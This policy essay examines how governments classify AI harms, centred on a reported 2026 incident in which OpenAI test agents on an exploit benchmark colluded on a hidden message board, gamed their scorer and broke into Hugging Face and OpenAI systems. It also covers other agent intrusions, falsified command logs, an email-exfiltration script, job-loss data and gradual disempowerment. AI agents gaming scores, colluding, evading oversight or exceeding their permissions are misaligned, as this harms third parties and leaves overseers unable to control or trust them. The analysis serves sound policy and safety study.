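The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do, but had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

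Two of these investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI gave them six days in its offices and did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information from their text. They studied about 1,300 agent transcripts. The counts are approximate because the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied for much of the reading on AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

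The trouble began two months before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the accompanying technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | one left a note asking other agents for a missing file | nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
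| Late May | several traded notes and reached the internet without permission | a team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | they probed OpenAI's research network | on-call staff, who found the message board and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | they overloaded a shared server until it failed | security staff, who took the server offline and later rebuilt it |
| 11–13 July | they broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July |
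| 19 July | they took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI's security staff, after an automatic alert |

Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

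Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The sighting in late May came nearly eight weeks before OpenAI made the connection, and the June alert came 23 days before. After the server failed in July, staff responded as they would to a security fault. They revoked credentials, blocked the weak points, told the software's developer about the flaw and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response did not understand the significance of the message board.

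The pattern that the legibility explanation predicts for governments appeared first inside a company. OpenAI had a procedure for a compromised server and used it within a day. It apparently had no equivalent for agents that had started talking to each other, although people at two levels of the company had seen this happen. Pressure to keep testing might explain the 27 June decision equally well, since OpenAI has not said why its on-call staff thought the run could continue.

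### A summer of smaller incidents

Other companies then checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations, in incidents going back to April, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. One model had mistaken a real business for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Meta disclosed that a model had hacked another company during a test that an outside contractor had set up wrongly.

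Some incidents involved governments directly. An OpenAI agent trying to retrieve information opened non-public files on the Australian government's health-statistics portal. OpenAI said the agent saw no personal health data. Agents searching American federal websites also went beyond their instructions, and in one case found developers' access keys. Mint reports that they collected only public information in the end.

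Agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute also took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs, according to the institute's August report as summarised in *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article on military AI. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to get the change approved, but the human maintainer refused it. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off, so the rate of about 8 per cent does not describe ordinary use. Hindustan Times reports that 17 of the 19 recorded actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

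The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reports of AI systems acting outside human control, counted about 340 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March. The 30 days include the two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when journalists and companies were looking for such cases, so better reporting may explain some or all of the rise.

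Whether any of this was loss of control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and pointed out that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing systems. OpenAI had failed to constrain its agents for weeks, which meets one part of the UN panel's definition, but it could stop them once it understood what they were doing. The Eurasia Review article places the recent cases low on a scale that ends with a system nobody can bring back under control.

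### How officials classified the break-in

The first letters from Congress were about computer security and corporate negligence. Ogles (2026), the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 31 July about the limits of guardrails and the security of the places where companies develop and test models. He also raised a complaint from Hugging Face, which had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use an open model on its own machines.

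In a public letter, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, asked OpenAI for the logs and asked whether it had been negligent. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after his deadline, with part of what he had requested. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office called the reply insufficient and used it to compile a list of security errors, including improper isolation of the agents.

In September two senators went further. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. CyberScoop reports that he planned to examine both the hack and the claims that new AI products pose an "existential risk". MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports his complaint that the outside investigators could not query the model involved in 95 per cent of the attack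 activity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked about evasion of monitoring. He wrote in a letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) that OpenAI had reportedly restricted independent auditing, and that changes to its newest model had made it harder to audit and more prone to deception.

These questions are close to the core of loss of control, which is evidence against the idea that officials could see only a hack. But Hawley and Blumenthal had put loss of control into a bill a year earlier, so they already knew the concept when the break-in happened. The committee chairman responsible for cybersecurity asked about cybersecurity. The earlier work of members of Congress seems to predict their questions better than the facts of the case do.

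Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information for evaluating its models, which would send the problem to existing agencies. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) describes the Senate investigation as a mild concession to public opinion, because most AI bills had not reached a committee vote.

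The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, used another category, consumer harm. A person familiar with its inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies said it would probably look at harm to consumers from rogue AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The break-in made the inquiry more urgent but did not prompt it, since the commission had taken its first steps before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. The FTC also planned to demand information from METR.

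Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects talk of agents that "break loose". He said at an event in September that if somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This view is practical because it leaves a company to hold responsible and spares courts from deciding what a machine intended. But it fits the July case awkwardly, because OpenAI had told its agents to attack the software in the test and they attacked somebody else. A regulator who treats the agents purely as tools can establish that OpenAI was careless without finding out why they did something OpenAI had not asked for.

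The Justice Department's category does not cover that question. Under a memorandum of 13 October, the department set up a task force to prevent misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, all of them human wrongdoers (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). OpenAI was a poor candidate for prosecution over the July attack. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who the intruder was, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

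Even automatic record-keeping put the event in a familiar category. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents whose entries a program writes. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated the day before OpenAI came forward, classes the breach as harm to property. That classification is accurate, but it would apply equally to a break-in by a human.

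Europe had a category that fit better, because its code of practice already names loss of control. The AI Office reportedly opened its October checks because of agents escaping control. An American agency with the same facts would have had to open a case on hacking, consumer protection or fraud.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a body to coordinate the federal response on 4 October. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, because he had ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence" in official communications. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* gives its leaders:

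- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management

Each already ran, or helped run, an organisation with other work to do. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA, the agency that defends civilian federal networks, had no visible place in the plan.

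The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build the system AI companies will use to notify the government when something goes wrong.

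The third area, control, matters for the legibility explanation. The Commerce Department dropped system autonomy from its list in June 2025, and 16 months later a similar list included control again. The administration and the other two subjects had not changed, so the summer's incidents are the most likely cause. The precedent they set appears to have returned control to the list, which earlier arguments and experiments had not done.

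It is less clear what the administration put back. The White House account does not define "model control", which could mean ensuring that people can stop a model or controlling who may use one. The word "accountability" suggests a focus on companies, as does the leaders' message to them that week, in which they warned against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". A science adviser could write the whole chapter about corporate duties, or could ask how testers would know that a model was deceiving them.

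The notification system is more definite. According to NDTV, developers are to send early warnings of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a user's trick for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, so the three named items are all computer security problems. A model that misbehaves on its own without breaking in anywhere falls under "other issues". The force will also set up a committee of law-enforcement and consumer-protection agencies. It discussed no new laws or rules.

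The first case shows that the leaders could respond to something other than a hack. An Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, which prompted the warning to the companies. Stan's account mentions no theft or break-in. But visa applications go directly to a government, where an official can see at once that something is wrong. Misleading letters from an agent to a company's customers would be less likely to get the same attention.

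Cyberattacks were again the main subject when the force met on 12 November. Its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. The discussion also had a deadline, because the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December. CNA also notes that AI firms had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The reporting standards could matter more than anything else the force does if they cover escapes as well as attacks.

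### A testing centre with a new name and no director

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had staff who could have studied why the agents behaved as they did. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in 2026. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government had dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. Members of Congress started asking in August why the reports on models had stopped.

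CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models in a few weeks. At market prices, that access would have cost 4 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget, not counting the investigators' pay.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Some people thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which allows secrecy and leaves out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. In September he had urged Congress, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*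 (2026), to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

The case for secrecy is stronger for hacking than for loss of control. A published test that shows how a model breaks into networks could help criminals, while data on how often a model deceives its operators would mostly help the people who have to decide whether to trust it. If one office handles both subjects under the rules for hacking, the public learns less about each.

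### What a hacking inquiry leaves out

Treating the break-in as a hack had benefits. It gave investigators a proven method, since they could list the stolen credentials, trace the intruder's path and get software makers to repair the flaws. It also fits the facts, because the agents did hack into a company, as agents taking a hacking test will tend to do when they misbehave. The difficulty is that people investigating a hack have no reason to ask certain questions.

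One of them is why the agents broke in. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible by mistake because the intended flaw could not be exploited. These 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but they had concluded from the test's published description that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each code.

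The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool or inspect the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues attribute the attack on Hugging Face mainly to this search. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to their tasks. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a good score. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and they could have passed with the codes they already had.

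OpenAI names four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also found that this general kind of cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. A detective who reconstructs the intrusion from 11 July onwards would not uncover that training run, and repairing every flaw the agents used would not undo its effects.

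METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether agents deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's summary of its proposal. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. It would also need access that companies can refuse, and the METR team itself observed that being too harsh might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. Hawley can subpoena documents, but sending a chief executive a list of questions is a poor way to find out what a training run rewarded.

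Hacking inquiries also overlook near-misses. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, after a context reset in which it lost its record of earlier work. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents, but was not sure. There was no victim, no stolen data and no crime to record. The same was true of the notes that agents left for one another in May, which were the best early warning anybody had of the July attack.

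Governments can collect such reports when they choose to. NASA has run a confidential system for reporting aviation near-misses since 1976, and pilots use it because its aim is to learn what nearly happened. A developer has less reason to volunteer that its model nearly stole email, because admitting it may lead to an FTC inquiry or a lawsuit. The force's idea of protecting companies that report attacks could be extended to cover near-misses.

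The hacking inquiry has no measure of control either, although the incidents suggest a possible one. The Eurasia Review article defines a failure of operational control as the point when responsible people can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain what a system does in the time available, whatever the system intended. Officials could record how long a system acts outside its permissions before anyone stops it. In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access on the 8th, and OpenAI started shutting down the tests 11 days later, on the 19th. The company acted within about a day of the alert, and the British institute acted within an hour of noticing its own problem. The delay came before anyone understood what was happening. Officials could compare the length of time across companies, though it would not measure how dangerous a future system might be.

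### Surnames for agents

Agents on the message board named themselves, usually after their tasks. The one that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. A second agent with the same task arrived about ten hours later and took the name PHASEONE with a different ending, so that others could tell them apart. It became the chief organiser of the attempts to fool the scorer. Like by-names in a medieval village, these names made sense to insiders but not to outsiders such as tax collectors. The outside investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in some project, and learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit.

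Hugging Face, by contrast, had a full account of what the intruder did but nothing that connected it to an owner. Permanent surnames solved that problem for Scott's tax officials, and Chan and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of a system would carry an identifier that others could use to look up information about it, partly to help investigators who do not know whom to investigate after an incident. With such an identifier in the logs, Hugging Face might have called OpenAI on 13 July instead of learning a week later whose system it was.

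Identifiers would be weakest against agents that have escaped their restrictions. Tuscan households resisted registration because they knew what it was for, and these agents have similar reasons to drop their identifiers, or at least no reason to keep them. The July agents used other people's credentials, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked contained false records of the commands an agent had run, though all on a small scale. Voluntary identifiers would cover only well-behaved agents. To catch the rest, websites and cloud companies would have to turn away any agent that could not show a valid identifier, much as states eventually made surnames compulsory.

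Incident notices do the same job for events. A notice that gives the company, the date and the kind of incident lets an official compare cases from developers who do not share their records, and California's law already requires a few such notices. Like a surname, the notice identifies an incident but does not describe it. "OpenAI, July, unauthorised access" would be a correct entry for the Hugging Face attack, and officials would file it beside ordinary break-ins by people. Whether anybody later learned that the agents were trying to pass an impossible exam would depend on what the company wrote in the box for further details, and on whether someone at the receiving office had the time and training to read it.

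## Job losses and the slow loss of human influence: diffuse harms with and without statistics

Some of the harms people fear from AI are diffuse. They build up over many people and many years, so California's "single incident" condition leaves them out. Job loss is the most familiar example. Another is gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over human roles in running them. Neither harm has an attacker or a date, but governments have counted jobs for decades, while it is unclear what anyone would count to detect a loss of influence. Comparing the two can therefore help show whether governments miss harms because they are diffuse or because no office collects a statistic on them.

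### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of firms about their revenue, staff and hours in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and in 2023 it began asking about AI. That September, 3.7 per cent of firms said they used it. By mid-2025 about 9 per cent did, in line with what firms had predicted six months earlier, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026).

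In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company might not think of itself as producing goods or services in the sense a factory does, and that many firms use AI in finance, sales and customer service, which are not production. Ramp publishes its own index of AI use, so it had a reason to find fault, but reported use nearly doubled under the new question, to 18 per cent, which supports its criticism. Reported use then stayed between 17 and 20 per cent until May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and TechInformed gives just over 21 per cent for the second quarter.

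Part of the nearly sixfold rise from 3.7 to 21 per cent therefore comes from the change in the question's wording. If the old wording always missed the same proportion of users, the real increase was closer to threefold. Like the foresters' tables, the old question left out uses it had no category for.

The measured rate of AI use also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that the 18 per cent of firms using AI employed 32 per cent of workers, so the average user had about twice as many staff as the average non-user. The paper relies on extra questions about business functions and workers' tasks that the bureau added to the survey for twelve weeks. The bureau could add them quickly because it already had the sample, the questionnaire and the staff.

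None of this measures job loss. A firm that uses AI may employ fewer or more people because of it, and the survey has no question about which of the firm's vacancies would have existed without AI.

### A gap among the young

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the best-known attempt to connect AI with employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used private payroll records from ADP, a company that pays wages on behalf of employers. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

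They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups. The same calculation a year earlier gave 15 per cent. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

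The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, while the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. This makes the harm hard to see even in a country that counts jobs carefully, because a graduate who was never hired does not appear in redundancy records and usually cannot name the employer that would have hired her.

The monthly household survey that produces the official unemployment rate was too small to show the pattern clearly, because it interviews few people in any one combination of age and occupation. A larger annual government survey shows a much weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 2.2 percentage points in that survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. ADP's sample has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the whole economy.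 Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that some government administrative records show patterns consistent with their findings, which they call early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

Two of their checks support that caution. Employment in exposed occupations had boomed relative to the rest during the pandemic and was already falling back before ChatGPT existed. By mid-2026 the relative position of young workers in those occupations had dropped about 30 points from its 2020 peak, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The estimated gap also halved, from about 18 points to 9, when the team compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. Something other than AI may have been hurting young graduates. Or AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the team was trying to measure.

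### AI or working from home

Google economists attributed the Stanford study's findings to rising interest rates when its first version appeared, Fortune (2026) reports. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap only narrowed from 17.9 points to 17.8.

Remote work is a much stronger rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that juniors cost more to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, so firms prefer people who already know the work. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Across occupations, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI have a rank correlation of 0.77.

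Suppose that remote work caused the whole decline in junior hiring. If we treat 0.77 as an ordinary correlation between the two exposures, an economist who looked only at AI exposure would still find an effect about 77 per cent as large as the true effect of remote work. The same error would occur in reverse if AI were the real cause and the economist looked only at remote work. When Lambert and Schindler tested each exposure separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either one went with a fall of 4 to 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one calculation, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect mostly disappeared.

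The timing also counts against AI as the only cause. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a commentary on the paper, points out that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Fortune, the total fall is roughly 8 to 11 points, so about half of it came before the release. The timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation, because offices emptied in 2020, two years before the decline began.

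Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They think the two teams disagree because their records differ. Brynjolfsson's team uses payrolls and defines juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and define juniors by position and work history. Lambert and Schindler say their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and do not rule out large effects of AI on work.

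Officials need to know the cause because the remedies differ. The University of Warwick's press release about the study, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*, describes remote work as the more manageable problem, since employers can reorganise training and mentoring. It also asks for detailed data on how workplaces adopt AI. The Census Bureau's extra questions are a start, but separating the two causes would require matching the answers with records of whom each firm hired and how often those people came to the office.

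### How people could lose influence without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the claim that large social systems currently serve people fairly well, though imperfectly, and that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to run. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second kind of influence more important, and easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

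People have money to spend mostly because somebody needs their labour. Workers have received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for nearly all human work, that income shrinks, and so does ordinary customers' power to decide what firms produce.

Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to states funded by oil, which can more easily ignore their citizens. An automated police force would have no officers who might disobey an order to fire on a crowd.

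Their argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, which weakens that limit. They could also test variations of an idea much faster than people develop resistance to the harmful ones.

The systems might not correct one another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can buy coffee again, but they now depend for their income on a state that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, companies made rich by automation can pay for lobbying and advertising that favour more of it. Eventually, people would be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps including their own survival, and could not reverse the loss.

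People could gradually lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, if competition punished the firms and countries that kept people in charge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

Ordinary statistics could look excellent for much of the process. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. GDP would look healthy, as the yields of the replanted forests did at first.

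### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical online essay, asks why societies could not respond to the problems of disempowerment as they emerge. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who resists ends up worse off and loses ground to rivals who do not. Governments have restrained profitable practices before, such as child labour, but they did so while they still needed workers and voters. AI is supposed to remove that dependence, so Kulveit and colleagues' answer is more convincing for a late stage of disempowerment than for an early one. The essay's objection also assumes that somebody would notice the problems in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control over military systems might go undetected until people had already ceded authority.

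Another objection is that people who own the AI systems, or shares in the companies that run them, can live on profits instead of wages and still decide what the economy produces. But a person with no wages has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting her property. Formal ownership can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. The monarchy is a mixed example, though, because British kings lost much of their power in open conflict that everyone could see, when Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and their successors drove out James II.

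Some critics argue that the outcome would not necessarily be bad. The sceptical essay argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to AI systems with good aims could be a great improvement. When Kulveit (2025) announced the paper on an online forum, Matthew Barnett replied that aristocrats also lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and that few people now regret it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because other people gained what the aristocrats lost. In the case Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody might gain, unless one also counts the interests of the AI systems.

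Even critics who accept the mechanism may think the outcome unlikely. The sceptical essay gives one person's guess that it is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few human hands or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with bad aims. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability to compare with this.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, challenges the assumption in several such accounts that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption deserves scrutiny because a society with failing institutions might be unable to keep chip factories and power grids running.

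### Proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues treat measurement as the first task and suggest several quantities to measure. The table lists each one beside the closest thing that someone already records.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Nearest existing record |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP; share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised spending by AI | labour's share of GDP; share of firms using AI |
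| Culture | share of widely read or watched material made by AI; number and depth of relationships with AI | signs of dependence in samples of chatbot conversations |
| State | complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policy and security forces | length of statutes, which reveals little about AI |

Existing statistics cover the economic row best, so the contrast with job loss is less sharp there. A fall in labour's share of GDP after a century of stability would be an early sign that people were losing influence, and statisticians would routinely report it. But they could not tell whether people were also losing control of decisions, because a company that replaces its directors' judgement with a model's may keep every director on the payroll.

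*Who's in Charge?*, a study from January 2026, comes closest to an indicator already in use. It tracks signs of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations over time. By November 2025, about 4 per cent of the interactions it examined involved a moderately vulnerable user, and cases in which users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs had risen markedly since June. This rise, however, was measured in conversations that users chose to rate, which may not be typical, and a change in who gives ratings could produce a rise by itself. The study also covers only individuals, and a country could lose control of its institutions without anyone holding false beliefs.

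*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a paper from March 2026, proposes signs that institutions are losing capacity and models the decline. Its main erosion rate is 8 per cent a year, a figure taken from research on how organisations lose knowledge, for example when they outsource work. It also tests rates from 3 to 15 per cent. If erosion were the only process, an institution would lose half its capacity in about eight years at the main rate, 23 years at the lowest and just over four at the highest. That range is too wide to be much help to an official deciding whether to act this year, and nobody has yet measured the rate in a government that relies on AI.

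Two other papers define the quantity without measuring it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines disempowerment as the gap between what a person could have secured at the start and what she can secure after following an AI adviser. The definition is exact, but it covers only one person with known goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes humanity's overall influence on a scale from 0 to 1, which it offers only as shorthand. It leaves open how influence is divided among people, so a country ruled by a dozen people and their machines might score the same as a democracy.

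Some official documents contain parts of the argument under other names. Britain's analysis of chronic risks and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 both mention damage to jobs and competition. But each lists such harms separately, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about how one harm worsens another. One co-author worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the British government funds, so officials could at least have come across the idea.

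### Diffuseness or the missing statistic

Job losses show fairly clearly that a harm can be diffuse and still be noticed. Nobody can name the day on which an entry-level job failed to appear, yet less than three years after ChatGPT's release economists had measured a gap, and other economists were soon disputing its cause using their own data. They could do this because payrolls, job titles and ages were already on file. The data had to be detailed enough, though. The official employment survey was too coarse to show the gap clearly, and the clearest evidence came from a payroll company.

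The lack of statistics on gradual disempowerment may not explain why it gets less official attention than job loss, because the two harms also differ in other ways. Job loss is familiar, and people who lose their jobs can complain to a legislator. Gradual disempowerment is mostly a prediction, and thoughtful people disagree about whether it would be bad, so a statistician would not know whether to report a rise in decisions made by AI as progress or as damage.

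Governments can also start collecting statistics because they are already concerned about a problem. The American government began its monthly count of the unemployed in 1940, after a decade of mass unemployment. The lack of an indicator for the loss of human influence may likewise be as much a result of official indifference as a cause of it. The Census Bureau could test this better, at little cost, by asking firms in its existing survey which spending and hiring decisions they leave to AI without a person's approval. If ministers and legislators then began to discuss the answers, that would be evidence that the lack of a number had kept them from paying attention.

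## Other explanations, and whether visible risks get acted on

Several other explanations compete with legibility, and each fits some of the eight cases. The table rates the hazards in those cases on the six features of a legible hazard. Most rows describe a hazard at the beginning of 2023. The row for the Hugging Face break-in describes 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced its role. "Part" means that a feature is weak or disputed. For example, officials can name the developer of a model that escapes control, but not everyone holds the developer responsible.

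| Case and hazard | Lead agency | Statute | List | Responsible actor | Precedent | Accepted measure | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | adopted DNA screening rules with penalties in November 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110: evasion of control | no | no | no | part | no | no | named the danger in a definition, but gave no agency a task for it alone |
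| Compute thresholds: large models in general | no | no | no | yes | no | part | wrote a reporting duty within a year of ChatGPT's release; the EU added safety duties |
| Risk registers: loss of control | no | no | no | part | no | no | Britain gave it no scored public entry; the US Congress ordered a study of AI catastrophes in 2022 |
| California, New York and EU rules: loss of control | no | no | no | part | no | no | wrote it into laws and a code of practice from 2025 |
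| June 2026 order: hacking with AI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | gave existing agencies tasks with deadlines of 30 and 60 days |
| Hugging Face break-in: agents acting outside control | no | part | no | part | yes | no | opened inquiries into security, negligence and consumer harm; later put "model control" on a task force's agenda |
| Job losses | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | mostly counted jobs and firms' use of AI |
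| Gradual disempowerment | no | no | no | no | no | no | almost nothing |

The risks at the top and bottom of the scale fit the legibility explanation. Biological weapons and hacking had most of the features, and governments responded with offices, deadlines and eventually penalties. Gradual disempowerment had none and received almost no response. The cases in between fit less well. Job losses had four features, yet governments did little more than count the losses. Large models in general had only one clear feature, yet the White House wrote a binding rule for them within a year.

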